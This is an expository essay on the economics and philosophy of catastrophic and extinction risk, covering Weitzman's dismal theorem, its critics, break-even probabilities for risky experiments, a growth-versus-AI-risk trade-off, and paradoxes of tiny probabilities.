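Economists often judge how well off people are by their consumption, meaning the goods and services they use. Let C stand for consumption, with today's level set at 1, so that 0.1 means a tenth of what people have now. A lost dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so utility should fall faster as consumption shrinks. A standard formula with this property is

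C^(1−σ)/(1−σ)

where σ is a positive number that is higher for people who are more averse to risk. When σ is 2, the formula reduces to −1/C.

| Consumption | Utility if σ = 0.5 | Utility if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | −100 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | −1,000 |

The position of zero is arbitrary, so the negative numbers don't mean that these lives are bad. Utility never falls below 0 when σ is 0.5, but it has no lower limit when σ is 2, which Weitzman took as a plausible value. In general, utility has no lower limit whenever σ is at least 1. (At exactly 1, economists use the logarithm of C instead.)

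If σ is greater than 1, the formula gives zero consumption a value of minus infinity. So in an example where every outcome has a finite value, consumption must always be above zero, however slightly.

### A sum without a limit

Suppose consumption in two hundred years will be 1/2 with probability 1/2, 1/4 with probability 1/4, 1/8 with probability 1/8, and so on, with probability 2^(−k) of being 2^(−k) for each positive integer k. If σ is 2, the utility of the kth outcome is −2^k.

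| k | Consumption | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −8 | −1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | −1,024 | −1 |

Each possibility adds −1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total falls below any finite number. Yet every outcome has a finite utility, and average consumption is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or a third of today's level.

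Cato (2020), in *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem*, compares Weitzman's result to an old gambling puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, so it is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. The consumption example is the same game with losses instead of prizes, and its implications are just as odd. Anyone who maximized expected utility would rather cut everyone's consumption to a billionth of today's level for certain, with a utility of −1 billion, than accept the gamble, which has a 7/8 chance of leaving people at least an eighth of what they have.

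The sum has no limit because utility has no lower bound and the probabilities shrink too slowly to offset this. If the same outcomes had probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, each a quarter of the one before, their contributions would be −3/2, −3/4, −3/8 and so on, which add up to −3. But if σ is 3 instead of 2, each outcome contributes −3/2, and the sum again has no limit. The more averse people are to risk, the faster the probabilities have to shrink for the sum to be finite.

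Setting a lowest possible level of consumption always makes the sum finite. In the original example, suppose that consumption can't fall below 2^(−K), so every outcome that would have been worse leaves people at that level. The first K outcomes contribute −K in total. The rest have a total probability of 2^(−K) and a utility of −2^K, so they add another −1, and the sum is −(K + 1).

| Lowest possible consumption | Probabilities 3/4, 3/16, …, σ = 2 | Probabilities 1/2, 1/4, …, σ = 2 | Probabilities 1/2, 1/4, …, σ = 3 |
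|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | −2.98 | −8 | −191 |
| 1/1,024 | −3.00 | −11 | −1,535 |
| About a millionth | −3.00 | −21 | −1.6 million |
| No lowest level | −3 | No limit | No limit |

When the probabilities shrink quickly, the position of the floor hardly matters. When they shrink slowly, it determines the answer.

### Why limited data leave a thick tail

Statisticians call the improbable extremes of a distribution its tails. Weitzman calls a tail "fat" if it thins more slowly than exponentially, and he argues that people should expect fat tails whenever they have to learn about disasters from experience. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, Weitzman (2007) gives the underlying principle that the rarer an event is, the less certain people can be about its probability. People can learn what usually happens from a thousand observations, but few or none of those observations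 will record a catastrophe.

For example, suppose that growth in consumption follows a bell curve. If people know that its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 1, the chance of a result at least 5 below average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they think the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the chance rises to about 2.4%, because such a result is not very unusual when the standard deviation is 3. Uncertainty about the standard deviation makes the disaster more than 80,000 times as likely, even though both bell curves have thin tails.

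In Weitzman's model, people have to average over every possible spread, giving less weight to larger ones. This turns the bell curve into a Student-t curve, which looks nearly the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number turns the curve back into a bell curve.

Weitzman describes the result as a race between shrinking probabilities and growing harm. Suppose that the probability of m successive tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/m^10. If σ is 2, each tenfold fall multiplies the loss by 10. Two falls are 1,024 times less likely than one, so they add less to the expected loss. But five falls are only 9.3 times less likely than four, and eleven are only 2.6 times less likely than ten. From five falls on, each outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before it.

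More data raise the exponent, and if it is 100 instead of 10, the contributions start growing only after 43 tenfold falls. A floor at a thousandth of today's consumption, which is three tenfold falls, would stop the sum long before that, so people could safely ignore the tail. Enough data therefore make the extreme outcomes unimportant for any fixed floor, but they dominate again if the floor is low enough for the amount of data available. Weitzman thought climate change was especially worrying because people had few relevant data and no good reason to set any particular floor. He thought the risk from large asteroids was much easier to estimate because their orbits and past impacts were known.

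The theorem concerns *marginal* utility, the benefit of a little more consumption. For any positive σ, marginal utility is C^(−σ), which rises without limit as consumption C approaches zero. Weitzman proved that the amount people should give up now for each small unit of guaranteed future consumption grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The corresponding result for utility itself requires σ to be at least 1, where σ = 1 is the case of logarithmic utility.

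### A floor based on the value of a life

Weitzman made the expected loss finite by assuming a lowest level of consumption, D, below which people die. He based D on the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though none of them has put a price on any particular person's life. Frank (2017) notes in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* that economists often infer this value from surveys or from behavior that involves mortality risks, and that the practice is controversial.

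Let λ be the value of a life as a multiple of one person's consumption. To connect λ with D, Weitzman gives death a utility of 0. If σ is 2, life at consumption C then has a utility of 1/D − 1/C, which is 1/D − 1 at today's level. A small amount of extra consumption adds an equal amount of utility at that level, so λ = 1/D − 1, and therefore

D = 1/(1 + λ)

A λ of 100, which Weitzman considered a rough estimate for individuals, puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 lowers it to about 0.1%. He thought the right value for civilization, or for life on Earth, was presumably much higher than 100, but he didn't claim to know it.

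The formula also explains his 2007 remark that a very high value of life is essentially consistent only with a σ above 1. If σ were 0.5, falling from today's consumption to nothing would lower utility by 2 units, so a person's life could be worth at most twice their consumption. People who demand a hundred times their consumption must regard losing everything as much worse than a 2-unit loss.

Weitzman illustrated the importance of λ with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Let x be the share of consumption that people would give up to eliminate this risk. They should be willing to pay until living with certainty on the remaining share is no better than keeping everything and facing the risk. With σ = 2, this gives

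1/(1 − x) = 1 + 0.005λ

Weitzman's own example has a λ of 1,000, and the other rows follow from the same equation.

| λ | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The risk is the same in each row, but the sacrifice ranges from a third of consumption to nearly all of it. This is why Weitzman thought the floor could determine the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Choosing a modest λ gives a modest answer, and evidence about ordinary disasters won't show whether that choice was right.

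Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, tested a similar idea in a computer model of the economic effects of climate change. Frank reports that Dietz ruled out losses of more than 99% of consumption instead of choosing a value for civilization. In one set of results without emission cuts, the average estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was about $445, with a 5th percentile of $21 and a 95th percentile of $1,862. Dietz found that the estimates depended strongly on the tails, but that the weight given to future welfare could still matter. So a fat tail doesn't always outweigh every other factor once consumption has a floor, at least when that floor is as high as 1%.

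### The price of everyone's life

A simple way to set the floor for extinction is to add up the value of a statistical life over everyone alive. With 8.2 billion people at $10 million each, the total is

8.2 billion × $10 million = $82 quadrillion

World output is about $100 trillion a year, so this is 820 years of output. The $10 million figure is typical of rich countries, and people with less money would pay less for the same reduction in risk. With a λ of 100 and world output shared equally, each life would be worth about $1.2 million, and the total would be 100 years of output, which is still enormous but finite.

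Neither is a good measure of how bad extinction would be. One problem is that people's payments can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death usually can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because she doesn't have it. For the same reason, humanity couldn't pay 820 years of output to save itself. The $82 quadrillion comes from taking the rate people pay to avoid tiny risks and applying it to certain death, which no one would or could pay to avoid at that rate.

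These prices also come from choices made by people who expect others to outlive them. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job knows that if he dies, his children can inherit the money and his friends will carry on. If Scheffler is right that much of what people value depends on later generations, many would pay more to avoid a risk of dying along with everyone else than to avoid an equal risk of dying alone. But part of what people pay may reflect concern for those who would grieve for them, and they might pay less to avoid a sudden extinction because nobody would be left to grieve.

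Frank asks whether the value of civilization is just the sum of the values of the lives in it. On an equivalence view, a sum over living people at least counts the right people, though it still measures their lives by what they can pay. On Parfit's view, it leaves out most of the loss, since future generations can't pay anything for their own existence. The sum roughly indicates that the stakes are large, but it doesn't provide the missing value of λ.

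### Nordhaus's objections

The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought that Weitzman had identified a real problem but exaggerated its reach. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the argument with the example of building codes in an earthquake zone. Officials might plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years and ban buildings within 100 meters of a fault. They might then consider rarer, stronger earthquakes. Usually the best distance would level off, but under the dismal theorem it would keep growing, to 200 meters, 400, 1,000 and so on, so there would be no best distance.

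Nordhaus objected that nobody would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny risk. He imagined an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and a strike would reduce consumption to zero, people should spend the money even if the chance of a strike is only 10^(−1,000,000). He found this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. He suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely undesirable, much as Rendall treats extinction.

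This is a strong objection to the formula without a floor, but adding Weitzman's floor largely resolves it. If λ is 1,000 and the chance of a strike is 10^(−20), the world should give up about 10^(−17) of its consumption. World output is $100 trillion, so that would be at most about a tenth of a cent.

Nordhaus's other main objection was that the theorem depends on special assumptions about probability. In a simplified version, the chance that consumption falls below a low level c is proportional to c^a, so a higher a means a thinner tail. The expected loss then diverges only if σ is at least 1 + a. In the example with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, a is 1, which is why a σ of 2 was just enough.

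To estimate the exponent, he looked at how far output per person fell during ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of at least 15% occurred in 11% of the periods, and falls of more than half in about 1%. His main estimates of the exponent were around 4, though the estimate for falls of more than 70% was only about 2.4. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require a σ of at least 4, which is higher than people normally show.

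These figures are useful evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about extinction. A country whose economy collapses can still receive food, loans and refugees' remittances from the rest of the world. None of the countries in the data lost its whole population, and a curve that fits wars and oil shocks may not extend to the death of everyone. Nordhaus also acknowledged that the fat tail in Weitzman's model, unlike the one in his own simplified model, applies to the logarithm of consumption. This makes very low consumption much more likely, which is why the expected loss diverges in Weitzman's model for every σ greater than 1.

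Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's theorem, as stated, contains no policies, and that a divergent expected loss doesn't always make it hard to choose between them. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, for example, the loss from them is the same whatever people do, so it doesn't affect the choice. Or suppose a policy raised consumption from 1/2 to 1 in the first outcome of the original example and left the other outcomes unchanged. It would improve expected utility by 1/2, even though the sum would have no limit with or without it.

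Weitzman anticipated the complaint about infinity in his 2009 article. He said the infinity symbol was easy to remove by limiting utility or cutting off the worst outcomes, and he had done so himself. But the number that replaced it could still be arbitrarily large, and its size would depend on a limit that people didn't understand. His claim was about very large losses, which economists had been leaving out of their calculations. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particulars, and argued that improbable disasters could hardly fail to influence the economics of climate change.

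This reply is a substantial concession, because a finite λ allows trade-offs. The dispute with Nordhaus is then about how large λ is and how likely the disasters are. Nordhaus agreed that extreme events are sometimes extremely important.

### Which criticisms succeed

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the criticisms of the theorem into those of its relevance to policy, those of its fat tails and those of its utility function. He rejected the first two kinds but accepted the third.

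The criticism about relevance starts from the fact that the theorem concerns marginal utility. Even if the first small unit of guaranteed future consumption is worth any sacrifice, it doesn't follow that people should give up everything they have, because a guaranteed addition sets a minimum level of consumption. If everyone in the original example had an extra 0.01 of consumption in every outcome, the expected utility would be about −6.2. People should therefore make some sacrifice, but after that the amount worth giving up for a further unit would be finite.

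Millner replied that this assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum income in two centuries. It only makes the worst outcomes less likely, and unless it makes them much less likely, the expected loss may be infinite however much people spend. In his example, consumption and the probability of extreme warming both fall with the square of the temperature, and the expected loss is finite only if σ is below 1.5. If damage rises more steeply with temperature, as Weitzman had estimated, σ would have to be below about 1.15. This seems a good reply for climate change, though not for any danger that people can eliminate completely.

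The criticism of fat tails is stronger, and Millner accepted parts of it. A different way of representing ignorance about the spread would give thin tails. Physics may also limit how hot the planet can be at any given date, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. But Millner pointed out that the critics' models leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some temperature that has any chance of occurring, the expected loss is infinite whenever σ is at least 1.

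That argument preserves Weitzman's conclusion, but only by using a formula that gives an outcome with zero consumption a utility of minus infinity. The infinite expected loss then comes from the value assigned to that one outcome, and no longer from adding up finite losses. People who deny that extinction is infinitely bad will reject the formula.

Millner therefore took the criticism of the utility function to be the important one. He suggested alternative functions that behave normally at ordinary levels of consumption but stay finite at zero. A simple example is −1/(C + v), where v is a small positive number. If v is 0.1, utility cannot fall below −10, and the expected utility in the original example is about −3. If v is 0.001, utility cannot fall below −1,000, and the expected utility is about −9.5. The choice of v can therefore still matter a great deal. In one of Millner's calculations,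 changing the corresponding number from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of future consumption by a factor of about a hundred million, though raising it further made little difference.

He argued that a bounded utility function nevertheless removes the problem for choices between policies, because events with a small enough probability can't reverse the ranking. Suppose that the best and worst outcomes differ by 10 units and that one policy is better than another by 0.1. Changing what happens in an event with probability p can alter each policy's expected value by at most 10p, and the gap between them by at most 20p, so the ranking can't reverse if p is below 0.5%. But if the best and worst outcomes differ by a million units, p has to be below 1 in 20 million. If the bound is very large, the risks that are improbable enough to ignore may not include any that people actually face.

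### How a society can lack a bound that each person has

Suppose half of the population would regard the collapse of civilization as a loss of 2, a quarter as a loss of 4, an eighth as a loss of 8, and so on. Each person's loss is finite, and nobody thinks anything worse could happen. But each group contributes 1 to the average, so the average is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. This average is taken over different people in one outcome, whereas the earlier one was taken over different possible outcomes.

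Millner's example uses the utility function −(v + C)^(−φ), where a higher φ means that a person suffers more from very low consumption. Since v is positive, each person's utility is bounded. In a simple case, v is 0.1, and the share of people with a given φ falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit increase in φ. If everyone's consumption falls to 0.5, each extra unit of φ multiplies a person's loss by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The share of people falls faster than their losses grow, so the average loss is finite. If consumption falls to 0.2, each extra unit multiplies the loss by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the average loss is infinite. The catastrophe then counts as infinitely bad for society, even though people still have a fifth of what they had.

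The result shows that a survey of typical people may not reveal how a society should value a catastrophe, since a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. But it doesn't show that any actual society should count extinction as infinitely bad. In a population of 8.2 billion, 32 halvings leave fewer than two people, so the average loss in the first example would be about 32. It would be infinite only with an endless range of people. The result also depends on how one compares people's utilities. If everyone's scale ran from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the average loss could not exceed 1.

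Millner sees a deeper problem with using consumption to describe extinction. The models take consumption towards zero but leave out any change in the number of people, which he calls "manifestly absurd". In effect, they measure the future by the average utility of the people alive, which is undefined when nobody is alive.

He prefers a rule that subtracts a fixed amount from each person's utility and multiplies the result by the number of people:

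N × (average utility − α)

α is the fixed level of utility at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose α is 1. Eight billion people with an average utility of 10 are worth 72 billion, and a billion survivors with an average of 2 are worth 1 billion. Extinction is worth 0, because no people remain. The loss from extinction is finite as long as the future it replaces has a finite value. A wretched future can be worth less than extinction, and if utility has no lower limit, it can be worse by any amount.

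### Why finite outcomes are not enough

According to Millner, Menger showed in 1934 that any unbounded utility function allows a version of the St. Petersburg game. If losses have no bound, some outcome is a loss of at least 2, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on. If these outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each contributes at least 1 to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. If no loss can exceed some number B, the expected loss can't exceed B either, because an average is never larger than the largest value in it.

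So a bound on losses is needed to guarantee that *every* gamble has a finite expected loss. Some gambles have a finite expected loss without one, as in the example with a total of −3. But relying on this requires knowing that the probabilities shrink fast enough, and Weitzman argues that people can't learn this from a limited number of observations.

The same problem can arise for extinction without any assumption about consumption. If the risk is a constant r per century, Thorstad's formula gives humanity (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is finite for every r above zero. But people don't know r. They might assign a probability of 1/2 to a risk of 1/2, 1/4 to a risk of 1/4, and so on.

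| Risk per century | Probability of that risk | Expected centuries | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 1/16 | 1/16 | 15 | 15/16 |

The contributions to the expected number of centuries approach 1, so their sum is infinite. The expected loss from extinction today is therefore infinite too, even though humanity eventually dies out whichever risk is the true one. If the Earth's habitability limits the future to ten million centuries, the expected number falls to about 23.

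The argument from sums can supply a bound like this one only if a single limit holds in every possibility that people take seriously. Proving that each possible future is finite isn't enough. Even if people are certain that humanity won't last forever, the expected loss can be infinite if they think it might last any number of centuries, however large, and the probabilities shrink too slowly as the number grows.

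## How much risk of extinction a finite loss allows

If extinction is a finite loss, how much risk a benefit can justify depends on how large the loss is compared with the benefit, and on whether we should weigh them by multiplying each by its probability.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an action causes extinction with probability p, a loss of L, and otherwise brings a gain of G. Its expected value is (1 − p)G − pL, which is above zero only if

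p < G/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with Russian roulette. A player bets that a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers won't fire, so his chance of losing is 1 in 6. If he stands to win or lose a dollar, the break-even chance is 50%, and he should take the bet. If he stands to win a dollar or lose his life, the break-even chance is about 1 in 10 million even if he values his life at only $10 million, which makes the bet terrible.

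| Size of the loss compared with the gain | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| A million times as large | About 1 in a million |
| A trillion times as large | About 1 in a trillion |
| Infinite | None |

A finite loss always allows some risk of extinction, but a large one can bring the limit so close to zero that the difference hardly matters in practice.

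The formula assumes that doing nothing is safe. If humanity already faces a risk q, the limit on the *added* risk is (1 − q)G/(G + L), so an existing risk of 10% lowers the limit by only a tenth. An action that reduces the total risk needs no other benefit to justify it.

### Three in a million

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans in an unstoppable chain reaction. A chance of three in a million has become attached to this story. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the figure to an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

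Probably no one calculated such a chance. The Los Alamos report on the question argued from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. It recommended further work, but Kent found no probability in it and no results from which to derive one. In 2000 the physicist Hans Bethe, a key figure in the original work, suggested to Kent that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton did regard about three in a million as the highest acceptable risk.

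Whether he was right depends on how bad extinction would have been. About 2.3 billion people were alive then. The table gives the expected loss at Compton's limit and the highest risk people should have accepted if the test, provided it didn't cause extinction, would have saved a million lives (an invented figure) by shortening the war.

| What extinction would cost | Expected loss at 3 in a million | Highest risk worth taking to save a million lives |
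|---|---|---|
| The 2.3 billion people alive | 6,900 lives | 1 in 2,300 |
| 2.3 trillion future lives | 6.9 million lives | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 10^16 future lives | 30 billion lives | 1 in 10 billion |
| An infinite loss | Infinite | None |

The second row uses Thorstad's formula with an extinction risk of 0.1% per century, and the third uses Bostrom's count of the lives the Earth could support. With a million lives at stake, Compton's limit of about 1 in 333,000 would have been reasonable on an equivalence view but too high on the others.

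By Bostrom's count, the expected loss of 30 billion lives is 13 times the number of people alive at the time. Hardly any benefit to the living could outweigh it, so the case for the test would have to rest on its effects on the far future. If having the bomb lowered the chance of some other equally terrible outcome by four in a million, the test was worth the risk. If nuclear weapons raised the chance of extinction in later decades, the test was a mistake even if the atmosphere could never have caught fire. Someone who thinks extinction is an infinite loss would forbid the test unless refusing it carried a greater risk of extinction.

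### Particle colliders

In 1999 and 2000, physicists assessed a similar danger from a new collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States. The fear was that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb ordinary matter until it consumed the Earth. This would require several unlikely things to all be true. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Brookhaven's panel called the disaster "firmly excluded" by theory.

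The panel and a second group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. The CERN group concluded from this that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. Brookhaven's limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

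Kent objected that these limits were not reassuring when multiplied by the six billion people then alive. A chance of 1 in 50 million would mean 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 would mean 60,000. The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd". But Kent asked whether the government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Presumably it wouldn't have, so the benefits were worth less than 120 lives, and a risk as high as 1 in 50 million would have been too great. This argument doesn't count future generations, so someone who holds an equivalence view can accept it too.

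The CERN group also wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over those 50 million decades, a risk at the limit of 1 in 50 million per decade would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. An early version of the Brookhaven report described a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew its reassuring comments after Kent criticized them.

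Kent then compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which, as he read it, allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone would require a yearly risk of catastrophe well below 10^−15. If the loss included his estimate of 10^17 future lives, the limit would be 10^−22. Some physicists proposed a much easier test, that the risk be smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a natural risk doesn't justify adding a new one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend it by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

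Kent's criticism of the safety claims is convincing, but his calculation uses an upper limit where the break-even formula needs a probability. A chance below 1 in 50 million could be zero, and Kent says it would be if current theory is correct. He recommends assuming the worst when asking whether the limit alone is reassuring enough, which is fair for that question, but a decision about the collider should also consider the theoretical arguments.

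Those arguments may be wrong, however. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that the chance of a flaw in a safety argument can be far greater than the risk the argument estimates. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a trillion, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in ten billion, a hundred times the calculated figure. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

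### How much to spend on checking

If every safety argument might be flawed, people could keep checking indefinitely. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that the size of the possible harm seems to justify spending unlimited time and money investigating each danger, until nothing is left for anything else. He thinks people who call for attention to such dangers have to explain where the spending should stop.

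If extinction is a finite loss L with probability p, spending on studying a danger should never exceed pL, because learning about the danger can't be worth more than removing it. For a new technology, the limit is often lower. If people can safely do without the technology, they should never spend more on checking it than they would gain by using it. This lower limit holds even if extinction is an infinite loss, but it doesn't apply to asteroids, because people can't avoid that danger by giving up a technology.

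Munthe doesn't think it helps that there are many dangers, because once people have used all their resources on the first, they can no longer address the others. That seems a weak argument, because people can compare the dangers before they commit any resources. Olle Häggström, who takes such dangers seriously, has answered that he and other advocates ask only for moderate investigation. Munthe replies that they still have to justify asking for so little when the possible harm is so great. If the loss is finite, a small enough probability justifies it. Munthe also makes a more promising proposal, that if there is a "good enough" option, people should be willing to give up much more for precaution before choosing anything riskier. For example, if a safe technology does most of what a dangerous one would do, taking the risk brings little extra gain.

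### What a bound changes

Kent assumes that the deaths of many people are at least as bad as the same number of single deaths added together. On a bounded scale this can't always be true. For example, let the badness of losing n lives be

n/(1 + n/10^10)

The loss of a million lives counts almost in full on this scale, but no loss can count for more than ten billion lives, so the loss of 10^16 future lives counts for just under ten billion. The highest extinction risk worth taking to save a million lives is therefore about 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 10 billion without the limit. So a limit on losses can make people far more willing to risk extinction, even if they count every future life.

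A bound on *gains*, by contrast, limits the risk that can be justified. If gains have no upper bound, a large enough gain can justify any risk short of certainty. But if extinction is a loss of 99 and no gain can exceed 1, no gain can justify a risk above 1%.

In *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2023), the economist Charles Jones wrote about a trade-off of this kind, in which artificial intelligence might make people far richer or kill everyone. A one-step example with invented numbers shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the utility function. Suppose being dead has a utility of 0, life at today's consumption has a utility of 5, and a technology would permanently multiply everyone's consumption by k if it didn't kill them. One utility function gives survivors 5 plus the natural logarithm of k, which has no upper bound, and another gives them 6 − 1/k, which never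 reaches 6.

| Increase in consumption | Highest acceptable risk without an upper bound | Highest acceptable risk with an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 9% |
| 10 times | 32% | 15% |
| 100 times | 48% | 16.5% |
| A million times | 73% | 16.7% |

The two scales give nearly the same value for doubling consumption but different values for enormous wealth, because on the bounded scale someone with a hundred times today's consumption has almost everything that money can add to life. On the logarithmic scale, which has no upper bound, a large enough fortune would justify even a 99% chance of extinction. That seems a good reason to doubt that the logarithm describes how much extreme wealth is worth.

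Even the bounded scale allows a surprisingly high risk of extinction, and counting future generations doesn't necessarily reduce the risk it allows. If everyone who ever lives would enjoy the higher consumption, counting future people increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the break-even probability of extinction stays the same.

The highest acceptable risk is much lower if the same wealth would arrive later anyway, and it falls further the longer humanity would otherwise last. Suppose people could have ten times today's consumption immediately by taking the risk, or safely in 50 years. On the unbounded scale, if humanity would last another thousand years with a stable population, the limit falls from 32% to 1.6%. If it would last another billion years, the limit falls to about 1 in 63 million.

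Jones later asked *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* People who care only about those now alive can get a rough answer from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth a hundred times one person's yearly consumption, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about a year of consumption, or roughly 10% of consumption a year for ten years. Removing only a tenth of that risk would be worth about 1% a year. So an equivalence view can support considerable spending on prevention if the risk is about one percentage point and the spending works.

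### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

A bound on value is one answer to a more general problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems a good trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years at a 0.1% lower chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

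Each trade looked sensible, but by making all of them she gave up a good year for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of value under uncertainty must have one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. A *timid* theory sometimes allows people to turn down a larger possible gain, however much larger, to avoid a slightly higher risk. The remaining theories deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

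The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Repeating this step enough times brings the chance as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the certain prize at the start, which makes the theory reckless.

The same argument works for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing ten lives seems worse than the certain loss of one, and a slightly smaller chance of losing a hundred seems worse still. If this pattern continues, people would eventually have to prefer the certain loss of one life to a chance below one in 10^21 of losing 10^50,000 lives. A reckless theory would also require accepting certain near-extinction to avoid a small enough chance of a large enough catastrophe. So even when all losses are finite, they can lead to choices much like those of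 someone who fears an infinite loss.

If the loss from extinction has a fixed size, extinction alone doesn't cause this problem. On Bostrom's count of 10^16 lives, a chance of one in 10^21 amounts to a hundred-thousandth of a life in expectation. The problem returns if people give some probability to futures of every size, however large. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes how someone who maximizes expected value might pass up enormous present good for a 10^−30 chance of an astronomical payoff. The paper proposes an alternative based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Neither a certain good nor a 10^−30 chance of something far better dominates the other, since the first is more likely to produce at least some value and the second is more likely to produce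 a vast amount. Dominance alone therefore neither requires the gamble nor rules it out.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is even worse. Whether people who maximize expected value are fanatical or timid depends entirely on whether value is bounded. Take any certain good and any probability p above zero. If value has no upper bound, some outcome is more than 1/p times as good, and a chance p of getting it is better than the certain good. If value has an upper bound, people who maximize expected value must at some point be timid, refusing a small risk however large the possible gain. On the bounded consumption scale, someone certain of a hundred times today's consumption would reject any further increase, however large, that carried a 0.2% risk of death.

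That refusal seems sensible. Beckstead and Thomas think a bound is much less plausible for other things, especially suffering, because another year of bad life doesn't seem less bad when there have already been many. They also object that on a timid theory, events in remote parts of the universe can affect what people should do here.

Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility curve, which levels off when the world as a whole is extremely good or extremely bad. If the universe is already full of happy beings, we are on the upper part of the curve, where further good adds little and we should be cautious. If it is full of suffering, we are on the lower part and should be more willing to take risks. The value of risking humanity's future would then depend on whether aliens are happy. He adds that if the curve is gradual enough, even extinction may change the total too little for the curvature to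 matter.

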